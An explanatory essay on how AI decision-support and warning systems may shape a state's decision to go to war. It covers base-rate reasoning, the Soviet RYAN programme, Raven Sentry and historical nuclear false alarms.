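# Using AI to help decide whether to go to war: risks at the start of a conflict and how to reduce them

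## What does AI do while a state is deciding whether to go to war?

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to read intelligence, warn of attack, forecast what an adversary will do and compare possible responses. This work informs resort-to-force decisions, which are a state's decisions on whether and when to begin a war or an armed intervention. The United States and Britain made such a decision when they invaded Iraq in 2003. A commander choosing which bridge to bomb during the invasion was making a different kind of decision, about how to fight a war that had already begun.

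International law has separate rules for going to war and for fighting one. The rules on going to war, *jus ad bellum*, include the United Nations Charter's ban on states using force, which has explicit exceptions such as self-defence. International humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, governs the fighting. Most public argument about military AI concerns the fighting: autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that the decision to go to war deserves the same attention. Toni Erskine, of the Australian National University, led a research project on the subject from 2022 to 2025 with money from Australia's Department of Defence. Steven Miller, of Harvard, convened its workshops with her.

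### From a satellite image to a leader's desk

Suppose a satellite photographs vehicles of Russia's 76th Air Assault Division near the Estonian border. (Start Magazine, an Italian outlet, gives activity by this division as an example of what NATO's new software would quickly flag.) The photograph passes through several stages before it affects anyone's decision, and AI can be used at each one.

First, a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures scans images from sensors, marks the shapes it classes as trucks or armoured vehicles, and gives each a confidence score. The US military set up Project Maven in April 2017 to automate this kind of work, because its drones were filming more than people could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East came to more than 4 million hours, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from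 the University of Southern Denmark. An analyst can catch mistakes at this stage fairly easily by looking at the picture.

Software can help an analyst judge whether forty vehicles is a lot by comparing the count with earlier weeks, combining it with intercepted communications and location data, and pointing out what has changed. An unusual movement may still be a training exercise. A forecasting system estimates the chance that such a movement will be followed by an attack, but public evidence for this kind of forecasting is thin. Erskine and Miller cite reported trials by Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, and by Silicon Valley contractors who worked with US special forces on predicting Taliban attacks. The contractors had many examples to learn from because the Taliban attacked often in a war already under way. Invasions of one state by another are much rarer, so a system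 built to predict them has fewer examples.

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that AI "coworkers" will help the agency's analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against professional standards. He added that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). But drafting the key judgments, the few sentences at the top of an assessment that a busy reader remembers, is a good part of the thinking. Ellis also disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as possibly the first anywhere with no human involvement in the writing.

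An adviser uses the assessment to work out what the government could do: reinforce Estonia, warn Moscow privately or wait. AI can generate options, simulate how the adversary might respond to each one and rank the results. The leader may never use any of this software, and may only receive a page or a spoken briefing of a few minutes. That briefing reports the forty vehicles only as "Russia is probably preparing a limited attack", followed by three options.

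Small errors add up from one step to the next. If detection, pattern-finding and forecasting are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three are right only about 73% of the time, and the briefing a leader reads may not show this.

### Warning models and language models

Most of the software in this chain consists of decision-support systems, which give people analysis, warnings, forecasts or recommendations and leave the decision to them. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same answer for the same input. Newer ones learn patterns from data. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by whether they describe what has happened, predict what will happen or prescribe a course of action, and note that many do more than one. They are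 also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

A statistical warning model estimates the chance of an attack from numerical indicators, such as vehicle counts, fuel deliveries or cancelled leave. Its builders choose the indicators and train the model on past periods for which they know whether an attack followed. Training gives each indicator a weight, and the model uses these weights to combine this week's values into a single figure, such as a 12% chance of attack within thirty days. Analysts can test that figure against the record. If attacks followed about twelve of every hundred periods that the model scored at 12%, the model is well calibrated. The estimate depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen overall, whatever the indicators show. The model can't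 account for anything outside its list of indicators.

A large language model is an AI model trained on text that can answer questions, write assessments and work through problems in words. It generates its answer piece by piece, each time computing what is likely to come next. It can take in an intercepted message, a diplomatic cable and a newspaper editorial together, without anyone first turning them into numbers, and it can respond to follow-up questions. But when it writes "a 12% chance", that figure is not necessarily based on a count of past cases.

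Erskine and Miller argue strongly that because such models are built to produce probable text, not to establish what is true, they "always make things up", and sometimes the result happens to match reality. This fairly describes how the text is produced, but only testing can show how often it is correct. Developers now also train models on whether their answers are right. That training works best where someone can check the answer, which is rarely possible in a crisis between states.

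A language model can also put a warning model's figure into prose, but readers may then not be able to tell which parts of the text rest on data.

### Decision support and automated self-defence

In the uses described so far, a person still makes the decision. Erskine and Miller describe a second way AI could take a state into war: automated self-defence, in which a system detects an apparent attack and responds without waiting for a human decision. One example would be software that strikes back after a cyberattack. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who took part in the project, gives another. In one of her scenarios, autonomous underwater vehicles belonging to different states meet. Partly because a machine cannot tell what a warning shot is meant to convey, the encounter escalates, meaning it moves to a more severe level of threat or violence, without any government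 having chosen this.

Deeks's scenarios are hypothetical. Governments have publicly rejected full automation for nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. But the line between decision support and automation is less clear than the definitions suggest. An officer with ninety seconds to accept or refuse a recommended response is formally using a decision-support system, but has little time to assess the recommendation. Erskine and Miller worry that a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons could likewise remain "in the loop" but do little more than endorse an output that he or she can neither understand nor check.

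### Developers, integrators and users

Developers build these systems, integrators fit them into an organisation and its procedures, and users act on their output. Dennis Müller and colleagues, whose study Erskine and Miller summarise, drew attention to the integrators because discussions of military AI tend to omit them.

US and NATO commands use the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan operations. It is an example of how the roles of developer, integrator and user are divided. The company Palantir built the platform and integrated other companies' language models into it, including Claude, developed by the AI company Anthropic. Military and intelligence staff use the system.

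In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon changed which AI models those users had. Until then, Claude had been the only model authorised for classified settings, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and the government ordered the model's removal. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified systems had moved to other models by September. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced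 Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Both men had reasons to describe the change this way. Neither mentioned a drawback that Scientific American points out, which is that each AI model fails in its own characteristic way. An analyst who has learned where one model goes wrong may have to learn this again for the next.

### What is known about present use

There is good public evidence about which systems armed forces have bought, but poor evidence about what leaders do with the results. By April 2025, US combatant commands around the world were using Maven heavily to share and analyse planning data, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO had completed its own purchase on 25 March that year for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

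NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, meaning that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. The alliance's military headquarters announced this on 30 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Some later accounts give the date as August because NATO's Joint Warfare Centre republished the story on 12 August. NATO's security board also cleared the system for the alliance's classified network. Neither step established that its forecasts or recommendations are accurate. The platform can run various AI models, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta, and staff added more than 50 applications to it during 2025. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated the opposing force's responses (NATO, 2026). This is close to the adviser's task of working out how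 an adversary will react, but a wrong answer in an exercise doesn't have the consequences it could have in a real crisis. The strategist M.L.R. Smith reports in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that about 550 people used Maven at the Joint Warfare Centre.

Language models have also spread across American classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on them. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as combining data, improving understanding of a situation and assisting "warfighter decision-making", which could cover almost any use. According to the same announcement, GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had over 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several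 steps) within five months. Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September described more uneven experiences. One refused to look at any staff product that had not been through AI at least once. Another complained that they couldn't build agents on the platform at all and got far more done with Claude at home.

None of this directly involves the leader's own decision. Writing in September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details about AI at the strategic level. Most reported examples involved finding and choosing targets, at lower levels of command. Maven's best-known use since then, in the 2026 war against Iran, also concerned targets. Governments keep their deliberations about war secret. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their central claim, that AI will increasingly inform these decisions, "remains speculative". They infer it from the spread of AI through medicine,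 aviation and criminal justice, from states' fear of falling behind rivals, and from technology companies' interest in selling to armed forces.

The inference is reasonable, and the CIA's plans have strengthened it, but the evidence today supports only the narrower claim that AI handles, and sometimes writes, part of the material from which advice to leaders comes. Even this role may give AI enough influence to matter. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to run their own systems, so a president could receive competing AI-generated assessments. But if several agencies rent the same few commercial models, their reports may agree because they share a source of error, and a president could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

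### Little time, costly misreading, and the need to ask

Erskine and Miller group the problems under four "complications". Machines may displace human judgement while an adversary still expects human caution and signals. Users may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and lose the skill to manage without these systems. Opaque systems may leave a government unable to explain why it went to war. The software may also change the institutions that adopt it, including their chains of command.

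Most of the list concerns harms, but the project's members also saw possible benefits. In Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that AI could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear. They base this on thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so it is a possibility rather than a finding. If AI can help in this way, users can also do damage through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than their own judgement.

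On the Estonian border, these problems amount to three practical difficulties. First, a government has little time, since it may lose the chance to reinforce if it waits for a clearer picture, but may provoke the attack it fears if it moves at once. Second, misreading the situation is dangerous. A false alarm, meaning a warning of an attack that is not taking place, could set off a mobilisation that Moscow takes for preparation to strike, while a missed attack could lead to Estonia losing its territory. Third, the mistake may never be discovered, because a state that strikes first seldom finds out whether the other side was really going to attack.

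The remaining difficulty is that users must be able to question a system's output by asking about its sources, its assumptions, its confidence and other possible readings of the evidence. A language model will nearly always give an answer, but the adviser needs a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually produced the output and not merely a plausible reason for it. An assessment such as "probably preparing a limited attack" might be based on an intercepted order, on the presence of forty vehicles, or on a phrase common in the model's training data, and the adviser has to find out which before the leader acts.

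## Can a machine tell that a war is about to start?

To judge whether forty armoured vehicles near Estonia mean an invasion, a machine-learning model would need many past cases in which an army gathered at a border, some followed by an attack and some not, but few past cases resemble this one.

### Few cases, and opponents who hide

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) gives three reasons why the start of a war is harder for a machine to learn than the fighting. Each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy. A war has one beginning but many later decisions to use force, so there are far fewer examples of beginnings. Past cases also may not fit the new situation. Engineers with too little data sometimes build expert knowledge into a model instead, but this requires a mathematical account of how leaders decide to go to war, and Müller and colleagues think nobody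 understands that process well enough to write one.

The opponent may also be trying to make the forecast wrong. In 1968 the Soviet Union used military exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. A state that knows which signs its enemy watches for can avoid producing them, or can produce them repeatedly without attacking until the enemy stops reacting. Repeated bluffs work well against software that looks for unusual activity, because they become part of the normal pattern.

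Testing is hard for the same reasons. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine a warning system in which some models compare sensor data with peacetime, others pick out oddities in intelligence reports and news, and a leader receives the results as a threat analysis. They warn that a realistic test of such a system may be impossible until leaders have made their decisions and the consequences have followed. In an exercise, staff can find out whether the software runs and whether they can use it, but not whether a real adversary would behave like the scripted one.

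Even the consequences may not show whether the system was right. Müller and colleagues compare it with encryption, which has clearly failed if the enemy reads the message and acts on it. A state that strikes first gets no such evidence about its warning, and neither does one that responds more mildly. If NATO reinforces Estonia and nothing happens, the reinforcements may have deterred an invasion, or an invasion may never have been planned. Developers who want to add this episode to the training data have to label it "attack coming" or "no attack coming" without knowing which is true.

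But everyone notices a missed attack, so the people who run a warning system have a strong reason to make it more sensitive and a weaker one to count its false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a warning system it reads:

P(attack, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given an attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(attack) is the base rate, and P(alarm) covers every alarm, true or false.

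Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and a system catches 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. Over a million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 95. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 days, so about 0.9% of its alarms would be real. Users would see three or four false alarms a year.

Many people expect an answer near 95%, because they confuse the chance of an alarm when there is an attack with the chance of an attack when there is an alarm. Improving the detection of attacks hardly helps. A system that caught every one would raise the figure only to 1%. The false-alarm rate and the base rate matter far more, as these examples show, all with a system that catches 95% of attacks:

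| Chance of attack that day | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 5 | 1% | 96% |

The third row could describe the same system during a severe crisis, when its alarm deserves far more attention. No one can look up the base rate for a particular crisis, so advisers have to estimate it. Two advisers who put it at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 will draw very different conclusions from the same alarm.

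A second system can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the original figures, two alarms together would raise the estimated chance of attack to about 47%. But if both systems are reacting to the same forty vehicles, the second alarm adds little.

The 95% detection rate would also be hard to measure. At 1 attack in 10,000 days, a country would face one about every 27 years. A system would need at least 20 attacks to catch exactly 95% of them, which would take about 550 years. Developers can measure false alarms much sooner, if they can tell which alarms were false. A detection rate for surprise attacks is usually a guess or a result from simulated attacks.

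An alarm that means only a 0.9% chance of attack can still be useful, because that chance is about 94 times higher than it was before the alarm. It may justify small, reversible steps such as calling in more analysts or moving aircraft out of danger, but it would be a terrible basis for striking first, because no attack is coming in about 99 of 100 such cases.

### RYAN's computer model

The Soviet Union tried to solve this problem in the 1980s. At a conference in May 1981, the leaders of the KGB, its security and foreign intelligence service, told senior officers about RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. The name came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The programme's leading proponent was Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982. The Soviet commanders of the time had lived through Germany's surprise invasion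 in 1941, and they expected new American missiles in Europe to cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) describes RYAN's computer model in detail. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board based this secret review on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, and the US government partly declassified it in 2015. According to the review, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

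The model reduced all of this to one number, a score for the Soviet Union measured against a fixed 100 for the United States. KGB specialists considered their country safe at 60 and wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage of the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of that point.

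The KGB's model calculated relative strength in elaborate detail, but it was a very weak basis for forecasting war. The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The model didn't test that assumption, and no amount of data on Soviet currency reserves could have done so. An American decision to attack would also have depended on what American leaders wanted, which a comparison of strength doesn't measure.

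The board thought such a model might have appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It did not know how much the results influenced them. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo, the ruling committee, a monthly report from the model, but the board found no military plan tied to the score.

### The car park at the White House

RYAN also had a list of warning signs for intelligence officers to watch. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the list using files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which worked on the programme with the KGB. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators in five areas: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them, "though to varying degree".

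Some of the signs were sensible, such as the distribution of nuclear weapons to aircraft not normally on alert and the hurried departure of missile submarines, both listed in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). Others were much more ambiguous: an unusually large number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls at the same time, and fewer meetings between the president and the press. Officers also watched for changes at blood banks, the mass slaughter of livestock and the removal of museum collections.

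By Bayes' rule, a sign is useful only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. The White House car park also fills up during a hurricane or a crisis in the Middle East. If a sign appears on 90% of days before an attack and on 30% of other tense days, it only triples the odds of an attack. The KGB could not estimate how often any of the 292 signs came before an American nuclear attack, because it had no past attacks to study.

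Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who wrote one of the essays in that collection, finds no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. He thinks much of the list belonged to an earlier age, when states needed weeks to mobilise. A third of America's strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without most of these preparations. Some indicators, such as stockpiling oil and killing cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war.

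Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, takes a more favourable view of the programme. He thinks the complete catalogue looks more rational than the extracts known earlier, and points out that RYAN's watchers had discovered the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. The watchers were evidently good at collecting facts, but working out what those facts implied was much harder.

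### Asking for signs of war

The best-known account of how RYAN worked in practice comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He described a "vicious circle" in which officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them, and officials in Moscow were alarmed by the reports they had asked for and demanded more.

The instructions removed the officers' judgement about what was suspicious, which would have made the reports useful. If an officer has to report every late-night meeting, and not only those he thinks are suspicious, headquarters learns only that a meeting took place. Someone in Moscow who receives fifty such reports from ten cities may think that fifty officers are worried, when they are all answering the same questionnaire.

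Pressure from above made the questionnaire worse. The board reports that Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to produce the first requirements, although the institute protested that it needed more time. It adds that some field officers thought the rushed results were badly conceived. Andropov also went to Prague to complain that the Czechoslovak service wasn't doing enough. The service's minister then told the country's leaders that a surprise nuclear attack would come sooner or later.

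Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, didn't remember the reports as alarming. He said that RYAN amounted to regular statements that a given country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. His account and Gordievsky's may both be true of different years or offices, but Gordievsky's description of the circle can't represent the whole programme.

The people running RYAN worried about deception. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the indicators needed revision and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quotes the FBI as saying that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had passed on material about military programmes and strategies that could have implied an intention to strike first. RYAN was searching for signs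 of that intention, so such material could have given it false evidence. A modern model that reads intelligence reports would have the same weakness, because it can't detect from a document's text that someone planted it.

RYAN continued long after the fears behind it had faded. The surviving monthly summaries run to April 1989. One from September 1987 reports NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles under a title about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack. Eight years without an attack had not shown the KGB whether the programme worked, since there would also have been no attack if the United States had never planned one.

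### How close did it come?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Several signs on RYAN's list appeared during the exercise or in the manoeuvres leading up to it. Aircraft had carried 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence, staff put on protective gear, and NATO used a new message format for nuclear orders. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

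Historians disagree about what this alert meant. The board concluded in 1990 that some Soviet leaders had truly feared an American first strike, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without intending to. The National Security Archive (2025) supports this view with a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. Perroots wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The archive also cites a complaint in a February 1984 analysis in the Soviet General Staff's journal that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack.

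The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), rejects the idea of a near miss. He draws on archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about the programme had yet to be made. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYAN existed, but none connects it with the exercise. Andropov had said in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles also notes that scholars who use Eastern archives tend to reach less alarming conclusions than those who rely on Western ones.

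His evidence is strong on RYAN itself. Its builders were still arguing about what to put in it, so Soviet leaders probably did not come close to starting a nuclear war on its advice. The evidence is weaker on the other reasons Soviet leaders and commanders had for fear, and the air forces' alert still needs an explanation. The National Security Archive (2018) describes the shortage of Soviet documents as a central problem for historians of the period, and the KGB's archives have never been generally open. CIA analysts admitted in a secret study that they did not know how much of the "war scare" was real fear and how much was useful to people within the Soviet security services.

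American intelligence had been much more confident at the time, telling President Reagan in May and August 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The board objected less to this conclusion than to how confidently analysts had stated it. It wanted them to assess how likely each plausible explanation was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly dismissed it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that the Soviet fear was probably propaganda. But treating real fear as propaganda would have been far more dangerous than the opposite mistake, so planners should still have taken into account the possibility that the fear was real.

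Perroots had seen the Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. The board praised the decision but noted that the officers had acted on instinct, without guidance about what the alert might mean.

### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry, an American project in Afghanistan, tackled an easier problem, which was predicting insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, described it in *Raven Sentry: Employing AI for Indications and Warnings in Afghanistan* (2024). American forces were shrinking in 2019 and had fewer people to gather intelligence, so officers and Silicon Valley contractors looked for patterns in unclassified data. They used weather, the calendar, news, social media, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks, some going back to the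 Soviet occupation of the 1980s. For example, attacks were more likely in mild, dry weather with little moonlight.

Spahr reports that the system had reached about 70% accuracy by October 2020. He considered this comparable to human analysts, though the software worked much faster. A commander would want to know both how many attacks a system caught and how many of its warnings were right, but a single percentage can't measure both.

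Raven Sentry's warnings went to analysts, who could check them against classified sources and direct more surveillance to the area. The software did not order a response. A wrong warning therefore did fairly little harm, since it might waste some hours of work or the use of a drone. The analysts also got frequent feedback, because they could compare a warning about a district with what happened there over the following days and then adjust the system. The project ended when American forces left in August 2021.

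The Taliban attacked frequently in the same country, with similar weapons and sometimes in the same places, so the developers had examples that RYAN lacked. The high base rate also made each alarm more believable, as in the last row of the table above. The Taliban could change their methods to avoid detection, but the developers would soon have seen the results in new attacks. A government watching for its first war with a neighbour in fifty years has no such regular attacks to show it when its system is wrong.

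### Forecasting new wars and continuing ones

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have the same difficulty in a milder form. Their models estimate the risk of violence in each country over the coming months from data including past deaths, population, the economy, political institutions and news. The best predictor of violence in the coming month is usually how much occurred in the previous one.

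This makes a model's overall score misleading. Imagine 100 countries, 20 of them at war. During the next year, two of those wars end and one new war starts. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about 97 of the 100 countries but miss the only new war. To learn whether a model can warn of new wars, its developers have to score it separately on countries that were at peace.

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh tried to predict violence in countries that have had little of it recently. They call this the "hard problem" because outbreaks in these countries are rare and the history of conflict is no longer much help. They used software to sort 4.1 million newspaper articles into topics, then trained a model on how the mix of topics changed before violence broke out. News coverage improved the forecasts for peaceful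 countries, but because outbreaks there are rare, many of the alarms were still false. Mueller and Rauh therefore judged the forecasts by weighing the cost of unnecessary action against the damage of a conflict that nobody tried to prevent.

By that test, an imperfect forecast can be worth having. If a government responds to warnings with mediation or aid, it can accept many false alarms for each war it helps to prevent. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a pre-emptive strike, because acting on a false alarm would start a war. Also, most of the conflicts in the data used to build these forecasting models were fought within a single country, not between states.

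## Does AI give leaders more time or less?

How much faster analysis can help depends on how long a government has to decide, which may be months or seconds.

### Weeks, hours and minutes

Armies take time to assemble. Commercial satellites photographed Russia's build-up around Ukraine months before the February 2022 invasion, so Western governments could argue at length about what it meant. In October 1962 President Kennedy had six days between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade. He leaned towards an air strike at first, and might well have ordered one if he had needed to decide on the first day.

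A government that expects an attack within hours has less time to reconsider, but it can still protect people. In January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. American commanders then saw signs that Iran was about to fire missiles at Ain al-Asad, an air base in Iraq, and moved aircraft and many of their troops away before the missiles hit. No American died, though more than 100 suffered brain injuries, and President Trump did not strike back.

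A missile warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair described what would happen in the United States after a Russian launch. Blair was a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
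| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and crews authenticate it |
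| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

Blair estimates that a president would have about seven minutes to think. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. William Odom, a White House military aide, once received a false report of such a launch off Oregon. He told his superior that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

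Much of this deadline comes from policy. The United States keeps the option of "launch under attack", which means firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. The online strategy journal War on the Rocks dates this policy to 1979. American submarines are much harder to find and can fire later. In Blair's timeline, they start firing about 35 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded. A president willing to rely on the submarines would not have to decide within the half hour.

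The table also shows that even instant AI analysis could save at most three minutes, the time between detection and the first confidence report. Most of the remaining time goes on connecting people, briefing them and checking codes. Better software cannot bring the radar confirmation forward, because the missiles first have to rise into the radars' view. If AI alerted the president's staff at minute two, they would still have to wait at least eight minutes for the radars. The saved minutes would help if the president used them to wait, but they would also make it possible to order a launch on satellite evidence alone.

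### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The simulation showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and the computers automatically passed it to other command posts.

Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. They received data directly from some of the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. In a memorandum filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time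 as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

Brown also assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but also a strong reason to reassure Carter. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported in a letter published by the National Security Archive that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure after months of tests.

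The next alarms lasted longer. Pavel Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed them from declassified documents that sometimes conflict. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD had no sign of an attack, the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Then the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed no attack until 2:37, when they showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

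*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call, the third of which includes the president. This prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The senators accepted that the officer had called the conference to end the incident. Podvig finds this much too generous, since NORAD had already judged the information false at 2:40. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58, about 33 minutes after the first reading, by which time real intercontinental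 missiles would have landed.

A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and NORAD's staff couldn't see what they were sending. Three days later, engineers ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again, although many people now knew the system was unreliable. Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end that alert, 13 of them after the conference call had closed.

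During one of these alarms, Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report an attack by 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the episode to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The June alarm occurred at an hour that fits the account better.

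### September 1983

In 1983, ground radars could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. To extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, the Soviet Union had just started using satellites that watched American missile fields, as Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Shortly after midnight on 26 September, these satellites gave a false alarm.

The computers in Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's bunker near Moscow reported one American launch, then four more. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. The sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up this way only near the equinox.

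Petrov reported the alarm as false and later said he had decided within about five minutes. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, found nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov's reasoning was good, but it rested on an assumption about American strategy, whereas the radars could test whether there were any missiles.

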